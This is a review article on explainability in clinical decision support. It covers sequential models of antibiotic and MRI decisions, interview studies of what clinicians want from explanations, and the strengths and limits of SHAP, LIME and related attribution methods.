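# Explainability for clinicians: black-box decision support and models that are linear at each step

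## Decision support that follows a patient over time

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. For a long time this mostly meant risk scores, in which the doctor added up points that someone had assigned to a handful of measurements. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) contrasts those hand-built scores with newer models that process the patient's history as a sequence. Hospitals now keep that history electronically as a long list of dated entries, such as a temperature, a blood result, or a drug order, and software can revise its prediction whenever a new entry arrives.

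The most accurate programs for following a patient over time have usually been deep sequential models, neural networks that read a record in time order and carry forward an internal summary of it. Clinicians cannot read this summary, and without a reason for a recommendation they have little to check it against. Research on explainability in medicine tries to supply that reason. Some methods add a separate explanation after the network has produced its answer, while others change the model so that each prediction is a weighted sum of the patient's current measurements.

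### One decision a day

When a patient in intensive care has a suspected infection, a doctor decides each morning whether to give antibiotics that day. The drugs may be saving the patient's life, but they can harm the kidneys and wipe out useful gut bacteria. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international guidelines on sepsis (organ failure brought on by the body's response to infection), calls for responsible antibiotic use and for de-escalation, which means stopping or narrowing the drugs when possible. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the 2026 edition strengthened its recommendation of de-escalation over fixed courses without daily reassessment.

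Suppose it is the morning of day 4. The doctor has the latest temperature, white blood cell count, creatinine (a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail) and a few other values. These make up the current observation, xₜ, where t counts the days. The action, aₜ, is 1 if the doctor gives antibiotics and 0 if not. The history is every measurement and every action from days 1 to 3. A policy is a rule that turns history and current observation into a probability for each action:

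P(aₜ = 1 | history, xₜ)

The model has to express a treatment choice as a probability because two doctors with the same chart, or one doctor on different days, may choose differently. It has to include the patient's history because the same observation can mean different things. A temperature of 38.5 °C on day 1 suggests an untreated infection, but after three days of antibiotics it may mean that the patient is on the wrong drug.

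### Copying doctors and advising them

A learned clinical policy is a policy that researchers fit to past records, and they can fit it with two quite different aims.

Imitation learning looks for a policy that gives high probability to what the doctors did. In its simplest form, it is ordinary prediction of the doctor's next choice from the patient's record so far. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses imitation learning because trying out policies on patients would be unethical and impractical, and because hospital records contain no reward signal, a running score of how well the treatment served its purpose.

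Reinforcement learning needs such a score. The designers define one, for instance by giving points for survival, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total over the whole stay. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* describes how critical-care researchers have applied this method to decisions including fluids, ventilator settings and the start of dialysis. In a prominent example, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine to maintain their blood pressure. Across 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, their model recommended starting vasopressin more often than the clinicians had.

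What an explanation has to do depends on the model's aim. If a model imitates doctors, an explanation of it describes their practice. For example, "high creatinine lowers the probability of antibiotics" describes how doctors in the data behaved, and it is correct even if they behaved badly. Such descriptions are useful, especially for auditing. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021) used an imitation model to look for people whose doctors had ordered a brain scan later than the usual pattern would suggest, and flagged 6.5% of the patients in an Alzheimer's dataset. But a doctor who asks "why should I stop the antibiotics?" learns from an imitation model only what other doctors tend to do.

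When a model recommends a treatment, its explanation must justify the advice, which requires a causal claim that the patient will do better with that treatment than with the alternative. Hospital records are poor evidence for such claims. In *MIMIC-Sepsis*, Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025) assembled data on 35,239 intensive-care patients with sepsis and found higher mortality among those who received antibiotics. The researchers attributed this to confounding by indication, the tendency of sicker patients to get more treatment. An algorithm that treated the association as causal would advise against antibiotics. Statistical corrections help only to the extent that the record contains the doctor's reasons for treatment, and it often lacks them. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists clinician judgment and earlier treatment among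 the things its data may not fully capture, and says the learned policy should be treated as "hypothesis generating decision support rather than a causal treatment rule". An accurate account of how a model reached its advice therefore doesn't establish that the advice is good.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest policy worth fitting to the antibiotic decision. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, called a coefficient, then adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

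The total is in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the probability is one half, positive when it is higher, and negative when it is lower. The total is in log-odds rather than probability because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

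Here is an example with invented coefficients and two measurements, each expressed in standard deviations above or below the average:

log-odds = −0.4 + 0.8 × temperature − 0.5 × creatinine

Our patient's temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the creatinine is 1 above. The sum is −0.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability of antibiotics is 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.57. If the temperature returns to average and nothing else changes, the sum drops to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29. A reader can do this on paper and see which measurement changed the probability.

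The temperature coefficient means that each further standard deviation of temperature adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, about 2.2, whatever the creatinine level. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. One more standard deviation raises a probability of 0.29 to 0.48, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

These coefficients are the same for every patient on every day. If the model receives only the current observation, day 1 and day 4 get the same answer whenever the measurements agree, which is wrong for the reason given above. Researchers can add the earlier days as extra inputs; Huang and colleagues did so for their linear model by flattening several hours of data into one long row. Yesterday's antibiotics can then push the total up or down. They still cannot change how much today's temperature counts, unless someone adds a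 special term for that combination by hand. (A model that is linear at each step gets round this by using the history to set the weights anew each day.)

### Networks that carry a summary forward

A recurrent neural network (RNN) handles history by keeping a list of numbers, its internal state, and recomputing the list at every step. Pace and colleagues give the standard update, which in slightly simplified notation is

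hₜ₊₁ = σ(W hₜ + U [xₜ, aₜ] + b)

Here hₜ is the state before today's entries, and [xₜ, aₜ] is today's observation and action in one row. W, U and b are tables of weights learned in training and then kept the same for all patients and days. The function σ squashes each result into a narrow range, often −1 to 1. To predict today's action, the network passes the state and today's observation through another layer of weights.

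In a toy example, the state is a single number that starts at 0, and the only input is whether the patient received antibiotics that day (1 if yes, 0 if no). Each day the state becomes tanh(0.6 × old state + 0.9 × antibiotics), where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the patient gets antibiotics only on day 1, the state is 0.72 that day, 0.41 on day 2 and 0.24 on day 3, so it still reflects the treatment, but less each day. A real network has many such numbers, and each is updated using all the measurements and all the other numbers. None of them has a clinical name, which is much of what people mean when they call the model a black box.

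Fading is also a practical weakness, because an event on day 1 may still matter on day 6. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second, better-protected memory and a set of gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. One gate controls how much of the old memory the network keeps, another how much new information it adds, and a third how much of the memory it uses in the output.

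Most of the large models that researchers built on health records in 2025 and 2026 are instead transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. At each new entry, a transformer computes its summary from all the earlier entries within a window of fixed length, weighting some more heavily than others, rather than carrying a single state forward from day to day. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) turned the records of 118 million patients into sequences of events and trained transformers to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. On 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or beat models that the team had trained for each task separately, though it did worse on every diagnosis task for patients being treated for high cholesterol. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes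 a successor with 4.3 billion parameters that also covers children and predicts deaths. Both models come from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, and its academic partners.

These models forecast what will happen to a patient, which is different from advising what to do. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *TWICE*. They trained a much smaller transformer on one health system's intensive-care records. To predict an event, they had the model generate 50 possible futures for a patient and counted how many contained it. It forecast about as well as the best of 144 purpose-built configurations. They then added a drug order to a patient's record and had the model continue the record. The model had learned side effects of drugs, and an inert drug barely changed its forecast. But for the values a treatment is meant to correct, a drug with the opposite effect shifted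 the forecast in the same direction as the right drug. This would be expected if the model uses an order as evidence of the illness that prompted it. Even this level of forecasting accuracy therefore does not show that a model has learned what treatments do.

### Two test tasks and two scores

Research on readable policies has mostly used much smaller problems, and two of them recur.

One example is the antibiotic decision, using data from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Pace and colleagues followed 4,222 patients for up to six daily steps, with eight measurements a day. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, kept 4,195 patients and seven measurements: temperature, white blood cell count, heart rate, blood pressure, creatinine, potassium and haematocrit (the share of the blood that is red cells). They dropped haemoglobin because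 it tracks haematocrit almost perfectly, and a linear model has no good way to separate the effects of two nearly identical variables. The database version they used holds daily averages, which may include readings taken after that day's antibiotics were given, so they predicted each day's decision from the previous day's averages.

The resulting dataset is tidier than data from a real ward because it leaves out stays of under three days and patients with gaps in their measurements. For many patients, yesterday's decision is also an excellent predictor of today's. When Deuschel and colleagues grouped patients by their first four days, the largest group, 1,707 people, had received antibiotics throughout, and another 384 had never received them.

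The other task comes from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that follows people at visits about six months apart. At each visit, the doctor decides whether to order an MRI scan of the brain. The current observation combines a three-level dementia rating with the result of the previous visit's scan. That result is either "no scan" or a below-average, average or above-average volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, so there are only twelve possible observations. Deuschel and colleagues used data from 1,605 patients. In the nearly identical dataset used by Pace and colleagues, the median patient had three visits, so any network has little history to use.

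Both tasks score a model on how well it imitates what the doctor did, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce the doctors' mistakes. The antibiotic data come from MIMIC-III, which may no longer reflect current practice, according to Huang and colleagues, who call it outdated. It is still useful for comparing methods, but less useful for learning how doctors prescribe now.

Two scores appear throughout this literature. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patient-days. It is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen day on which the doctor gave antibiotics than to a randomly chosen day on which the doctor did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Because only the order counts, a model could halve all its probabilities and keep the same AUROC.

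The Brier score would detect that. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the doctor gives antibiotics and 0.81 if not. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, but that is the wrong baseline when one outcome is common. If doctors gave antibiotics on three days out of four, a model that ignored the patient and always predicted 0.75 would score about 0.19.

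On the antibiotic task, Deuschel and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.57 for logistic regression and 0.84 for an LSTM, with Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.13. On the MRI task, the AUROCs were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.71, with Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.15.

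## What clinicians mean when they ask for an explanation

A doctor who asks for an explanation of a model's output may want any of several things. Researchers add to the ambiguity because they have no agreed definitions of interpretability, explainability and transparency, as Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. For their own study, they use interpretability to mean how a model makes its predictions and explainability to mean why it made a particular one. In the framework they follow, transparency depends on whether the model's inputs have a direct clinical meaning.

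The invented antibiotic model above, a weighted sum of temperature and creatinine, has all three properties. It is interpretable because a reader can follow the whole calculation, and transparent because every doctor knows what the two measurements are. It also explains its output for the example patient. The high temperature raised the total by more than the high creatinine lowered it, so the probability is 0.57 rather than the 0.40 an average patient would get.

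A model can have one of these properties without the other. If the designers replaced the two measurements with two statistical blends of forty laboratory values, the sum would be just as easy to follow, but nobody could say what a high value of either blend meant for the patient. The model would then be interpretable without being transparent. An LSTM that takes temperature and creatinine as inputs has the opposite problem, because doctors recognise the inputs but cannot follow the computation. A separate method can still list the measurements that influenced the LSTM's output. Such a list is a post hoc explanation, and its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network computed, has to be assessed separately.

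The word "why" is ambiguous too. A clinician may be asking why the model gave 0.57, which the arithmetic fully explains, or why a patient with this temperature should need antibiotics, which is a matter of physiology and trial evidence. Clinicians in interviews often move from one question to the other.

### An early answer from Toronto

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each had to imagine a model that contradicted their own impression. In the intensive-care scenario, an alarm warned of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whose doctor had suspected nothing. In the emergency scenario, the model gave a high-risk score to a patient who looked well.

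The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction, what change in the patient had led to it, and how certain it was. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. Researchers often propose explaining a prediction with examples of similar past patients. The clinicians thought these were useful for a difficult diagnosis but not when time was short.

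A senior intensive-care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are", but added that this would not help much if the equation was variable and too detailed. A model that is linear at each step but sets new weights each day has that kind of equation.

Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because they asked only about predictions. Most later studies have the same limit, since they deal with alerts and risk scores. An exception is the study by Kelly and colleagues, whose model learned from past decisions at a Danish internet psychiatry clinic to suggest one of four treatments, a simple case of imitation.

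### Which measurements drove this output?

Later interviews confirm the interest in the measurements behind a prediction, but also show that a list of today's values is not enough. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The participants looked at a prototype that used seven blood values to warn of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Some wanted to see the normal range beside each value, or its course over time. One cardiologist said a probability of 83% meant little alone, but a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

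In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024), seven intensive-care doctors and nurses from a Bristol hospital described how they decide whether a patient can leave the unit. They look at trends more than single readings, and they consider what is normal for each patient, since a blood pressure of 120/80 would be abnormal in some. An explanation that reports only today's creatinine leaves out how it has been changing and what is normal for that patient.

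Clinicians also need dates. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to sixteen staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. It displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. Its timeline numbered the visits instead of dating them, and one participant was unsure how to read it. Another wanted to know the date of an entry about injection drug use. If a model gives weight to an old entry, a clinician needs to know how old the entry is to judge whether that weight is sensible.

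### Does it fit the physiology?

Clinicians compare the reasons on the screen with the ones they would have given. A cardiologist in the German study approved of an explanation because it ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, first, as the cardiologist would have. The HIV clinicians looked first for viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. They also expected to find housing, money and family support, because they use these themselves to judge who is likely to stop taking the medicine. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. Twelve of the fourteen linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning.

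A clinician's agreement with a model is a weak test of it, however. One of the Danish psychologists said "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then conceded that both might be wrong. The difficulty is clearer in an exercise where Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians alerts of coming deterioration, each with explanations from two post hoc methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. The clinicians were not much troubled by this, because the alert was correct and they would assess the patient anyway.

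That attitude is reasonable for an alert that only sends someone to the bedside. But the two lists cannot both fully describe what the model computed, and the clinicians could not tell which was closer. They also saw only correct predictions, so the exercise provides little evidence about false alarms that come with a plausible reason, where an explanation could do the most harm.

Some useful predictors are not physiological. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) examines CONCERN, a system that was in use at two US hospitals. It predicts deterioration from nurses' record-keeping, such as how often they measure vital signs and what they write in their notes, on the premise that worried nurses document differently. Its explanation will not point a doctor to a failing organ, but the signal may still be sound.

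Clinicians seem to want a story that links the input to the outcome, whether or not the link is physiological. The Danish psychologists found this story lacking when demographic answers appeared in the model's explanation. One complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". The model had learned only an association, which doesn't supply that story.

Clinicians can also doubt an explanation because it looks too simple. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed eleven Dutch clinicians from several specialties a simple chart of how much each input contributed to a prediction. The clinicians found it quick to read, but one thought it almost "not believable" for a complex decision.

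### How reliable is it for patients like this one?

A clinician can know which measurements determined an output and still not know whether to believe it. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or implement medical AI in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it included and whom the developers had left out, so they could judge whether their own patient belonged to the population the data covered.

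The paper gives the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Other researchers used it to choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A plain statement of which patients the tool was meant for might have exposed this error, but a list of the measurements that most influenced its estimates would not have.

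Overall accuracy figures did not satisfy these clinicians either. One pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 may still be poor if it has the wrong balance of missed cases and false alarms for the clinical question. The AUROC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, but a doctor has to act at one of them.

Clinicians also want to know how certain a prediction is for the individual patient. The Danish model computes each prediction 100 times, with a random 5% of its connections switched off each time, and displays the spread of the results. Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists on the clinic's screening team. The psychologists kept confusing the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they correctly understood that a narrow bulge meant the prediction was fairly certain and that widely overlapping shapes meant the team should review the case.

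This spread cannot reflect information that the model never received. All five psychologists objected that the model left out what patients had written in their own words. One described applicants whose scores indicate a clear case of depression but whose text shows that the clinic should turn them down. The intensive-care staff in Bristol similarly said that they learn things by looking at the patient from the end of the bed that the computer doesn't hold. Clinicians can supply missing information if they know what is missing, so a list of what the model did not use may be as useful as a list of what it used.

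### What should I do, and can I defend it?

Some clinicians want to know what they can do about a patient's risk, as well as the score and the reasons for it. In Wu and colleagues' South Carolina study, one participant said that the viral load already showed the risk, and that they still needed something to intervene on. Another said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that was the problem to fix first.

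Treating the explanation as a treatment plan is a mistake because the prototype used a post hoc method that highlights the features behind a prediction, and a feature can affect a prediction without causing the illness. The link between antibiotics and death in the sepsis records is an example. Helping a patient get to the clinic is sensible in any case, but correcting a blood value because it is at the top of the list of features may change the score without helping the patient.

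Other clinicians do not want to be told what to do. A doctor in Bristol was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action". This doctor preferred to see the evidence and decide, and worried that a system offering three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth. Schwartz and colleagues found that users of CONCERN disagreed about whether it should recommend a specific action. A senior doctor in the Australian study would trust such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. A learned policy for antibiotics or vasopressin makes those choices, so it probably needs more justification than an alert does.

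The justification also has to persuade other people. In the German study, four of the fifteen participants thought the chart they were discussing would help in talking to patients, and two had doubts. A junior doctor in Australia expected these tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over a colleague's intuition. If so, an explanation affects which team wins an argument as well as what an individual doctor believes.

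Trusting a device is different from taking responsibility for a decision made with it. Röber and colleagues asked eight clinicians about trust, and three said it comes automatically once a device has passed testing and approval, as it does with laboratory equipment whose workings they don't know. But one clinician asked how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought".

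In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalysed the sixteen Dutch interviews and found that participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong outputs. Certification can give a doctor grounds to use a tool, but it doesn't supply the reasons a patient or colleague may ask for.

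### Where clinicians disagree

The participants in South Carolina regarded explainability as essential for deciding whether to rely on a prediction, but one would open the explanation only if the model's risk level differed from their own estimate. These views are compatible if they concern separate decisions. A clinic needs to understand how a tool works to decide whether to adopt it, but a doctor with thirty patients may not need the reasons behind every output.

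Rahman and colleagues make a similar distinction over time, concluding that explanations matter most when clinicians start using a tool and less once they have seen it perform well. Their evidence is thin because participants saw a desktop prototype in a single interview and none had used AI-based decision support at work, so they were predicting their own habits. The CONCERN users had one to six months of experience with a live system and still said they wanted to check the factors behind a score before trusting it.

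Doctors who read an explanation only when they disagree with the model save time, but they won't check its reasons when they have made the same mistake.

The claim that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff also has little evidence behind it. Only two of the fourteen Australian participants said that experience affects the need for explanation, and the supporting quotation comes from a senior nurse talking about juniors. In Toronto, it was a senior emergency clinician who said that an unexplained gap between the model and the clinical protocol would make staff nervous.

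In South Carolina, the difference was between roles. Prescribers were more sceptical and cared more about knowing the exact variables, while support and coordination staff tended to trust the system more readily. Being accountable for the decision may therefore matter more than years of experience, though none of these studies separates the effects of the two.

Two analyses of the same interviews also disagree about how much technical detail clinicians want. The first stressed clinicians' interest in training data and performance. In the reanalysis by Mingels, clinicians asked how to use an output and act on it, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The two papers are not independent evidence, and their different emphases show how much the analyst's question shapes the result.

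The interviewer's question can also affect the answer. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would find it helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced the model, a question that invites a yes. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025), only three of the twenty participants brought up formal explanation methods, such as rankings of influential features, without prompting. Clinicians in that study preferred "practical intelligibility", meaning enough information to use the system safely without unnecessary complexity.

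Clinicians' preferences differ even within one clinic. One HIV clinician wanted a percentage for each contributing factor, and another had no interest in the weights. Several of the research teams recommend the same compromise, a short summary with more detail on request. This settles the screen layout, but designers still have to decide which facts belong in the summary.

### What interviews cannot show

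These studies each have between five and twenty clinicians, and many of the studies recruited through professional contacts, which favours people already interested in AI. Surveys attached to such interviews add little certainty. The HIV staff rated decision support quality and explainability at about 3.8 out of 5, and their ratings varied more than on any other theme. They were judging a static mock-up with no model running.

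A larger problem is that giving clinicians the explanations they ask for may not improve their decisions. In one encouraging case from the Danish study, an invented patient had low totals on all the usual questionnaires, and several psychologists found the case hard to assess. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation highlighted a single answer in which the patient reported having one. Some of the psychologists had overlooked that answer. But the model's suggestion was right in this case, and an explanation of a wrong suggestion could draw attention just as effectively to an irrelevant fact.

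Only comparing decisions made with and without explanations, including cases where the model is wrong, can show whether explanations help more than they harm. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews the interview literature because it was also unclear how hospital staff perceive these systems and whether explanations create new problems.

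### Eight separate demands

The interviews contain at least eight demands, and a model can meet some of them while failing others:

1. Show which measurements moved this output, in which direction and by how much, in a way that is faithful to the model's computation.
2. Show what has changed, over what period, and how the values compare with what is normal for this patient.
3. Use inputs that clinicians recognise, and relate them to the outcome in a way that they can check against medical knowledge.
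4. Indicate how certain this particular output is, and whether the training data included enough patients like this one.
5. State what the model did not take into account, such as free text or the patient's appearance.
6. Help with the next step, and distinguish a cause that treatment can change from a mere sign of risk.
7. Give reasons that the clinician can repeat to a patient or colleague and take responsibility for.
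8. Fit into the time available, with further detail for those who want it.

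## Why a deep sequential model is opaque, and what added explanations show

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls a model a black box if it is either proprietary or too complicated for a human to understand. If a company keeps its sepsis score secret, disclosure would solve the problem. Disclosure would not help much with a model of 4.3 billion parameters, because nobody could work through them. Even a linear model can be too large to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that no user can comprehend a linear prediction when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if every weight can be inspected.

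Even a small, public model can be opaque if its internal quantities have no clinical meaning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls the missing property decomposability, the ability to explain each input, parameter and calculation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes this from simulatability, a person's ability to follow the whole model.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by users' lack of technical training, and by machine learning itself and its scale. Training would help a doctor who doesn't know what an LSTM is, but it would not give the numbers inside the LSTM a medical meaning.

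Pace and colleagues printed some of those numbers for a recurrent network that imitates doctors' decisions about MRI scans. The network summarises each visit in eight numbers. One healthy patient had the same observation at visits 2, 3 and 4, a normal dementia rating and no scan at the previous visit, and the policy ordered no scan each time. The summaries were:

| Number | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
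|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2nd | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 3rd | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4th | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 5th | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 6th | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 7th | −0.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| 8th | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The seventh number goes from −0.9 to +0.6 to zero while nothing on the chart changes. It may reflect the time since the last scan, the run of normal ratings, or something that has no effect on the decision. The one-number toy network described earlier was easier to interpret because its state had only one thing to record. Neither secrecy nor size explains the difficulty here, since the code is public and each summary has only eight numbers.

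### How SHAP and LIME divide up a prediction

Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to a single output without changing the network. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the measurements and the payoff is the model's output. Suppose a network's average probability of antibiotics is 0.20. Given only this patient's temperature, it would be 0.50, given only the white cell count, 0.30, and given both, 0.90. If temperature comes first, it adds 0.30 and the white cell count then adds 0.40. If the white cell count comes first, it adds 0.10 and temperature then adds 0.60. SHAP averages over the two orders, so temperature gets 0.45 and the white cell count gets 0.25. Adding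 these to the average of 0.20 gives 0.90.

For M inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the inputs before i are exactly those in S.

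Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof takes v as given, however, and most networks cannot run with the temperature left blank. Software has to fill the gap, and the scores depend on how it does so.

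There are also too many groups to run the network on each one. Seven measurements over six days make 42 inputs, which form about 4.4 trillion groups. The usual version, Kernel SHAP, therefore runs the network on a sample of groups and estimates the scores by weighted regression.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a network's prediction for one patient. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few inputs to the network's outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

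The user has to decide how quickly the weight falls with distance. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a poor choice of neighbourhood, or of how to alter the copies, can make LIME capture noise. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the network's output bends sharply even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear fit. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result.

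These methods can catch faults that an accuracy figure hides. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. A list of influential inputs would just as easily expose a hospital model that relied on patient identification numbers, an example the paper takes from earlier work.

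### What goes wrong with repeated measurements

A patient's creatinine today is usually close to yesterday's, which makes it hard to divide credit for a prediction between the two days. In an extreme case, each patient's creatinine is the same on days 3 and 4, and the network uses only the day 4 value. One version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from patients who match on the known ones. It can then recover the day 4 value from day 3, so it gives each day half the credit, even though the network ignores day 3.

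The more common version assumes that inputs are independent and fills gaps with values drawn at random from all patients. Day 4 then gets all the credit, which is correct for this network. But the software gets that answer by running the network on made-up patients whose creatinine jumps overnight. A real network's training data would include few such patients, and its output for them may have little to do with its output for real patients.

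Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tried three ways of removing a measurement: deleting it, replacing it with the median for all patients, or replacing it with the same patient's nearest other reading. They preferred the last as the most realistic. In a patient with a steady fever, the median would create one normal temperature in the middle of the illness. The nearest reading avoids that, but if the fever has lasted for days, replacing one high reading with another barely changes the input, so an important fever can look unimportant.

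Even when anyone can read the model, an input's score depends on the baseline, the reference that the method compares the patient with. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from the average. In the invented antibiotic model, the temperature coefficient is 0.8 and the patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so temperature scores +1.2. If the baseline is instead a group of feverish patients whose average is 2 standard deviations above the original one, the score becomes 0.8 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.4, so temperature now lowers the total instead of raising it, although the model and the patient are the same.

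The Toronto clinicians wanted to know what change in the patient had led to a prediction. To show that, an explanation has to compare the patient with their own earlier state, so a chart that compares them with the hospital average doesn't help.

In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) argue that existing attributions also confuse the effect of a measurement's value with the effect of its place in the sequence. In their toy game, a hat is worth 3 points if the player draws it after a bag and nothing otherwise. A player who draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves scores zero, and so does any subset of these items kept in the same order. Shapley values therefore give every item zero, even though moving the bag to the front would earn 9 points. In their medical example, a network predicted a hospital stay of under three days, but reordering the same tests and drugs often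 changed the prediction to three days or more.

OrdShap scores value and position separately by running the network on reordered records. This shows the effect of timing, but a reordered record may describe an impossible hospital stay, with a drug given before the test that led to it. The method can hold some sequences of events fixed if the analyst knows which ones.

### When the methods disagree

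Explanations of the same prediction often conflict, as the two lists in the Australian alert study did. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreement. The researchers then compared six explanation methods. On an LSTM that classified news articles, they took each method's top 11 words and measured the share that two methods placed at the same rank. For most pairs of methods, this share was below 0.1.

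Explanation methods also disagree on medical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a language model that classified medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME agreed the most, but their mean agreement was only 0.31. Agreement was lower when the model was less confident, which is when a reader would most want help.

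Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because they measure different things. In the linear antibiotic model, a gradient method measures how steeply the output responds to each input, so it gives temperature 0.8 for every patient. SHAP measures the effect of a patient's difference from the average, so it gives temperature zero for a patient of average temperature. Both numbers are correct, but a screen that labels them both "importance" will mislead people.

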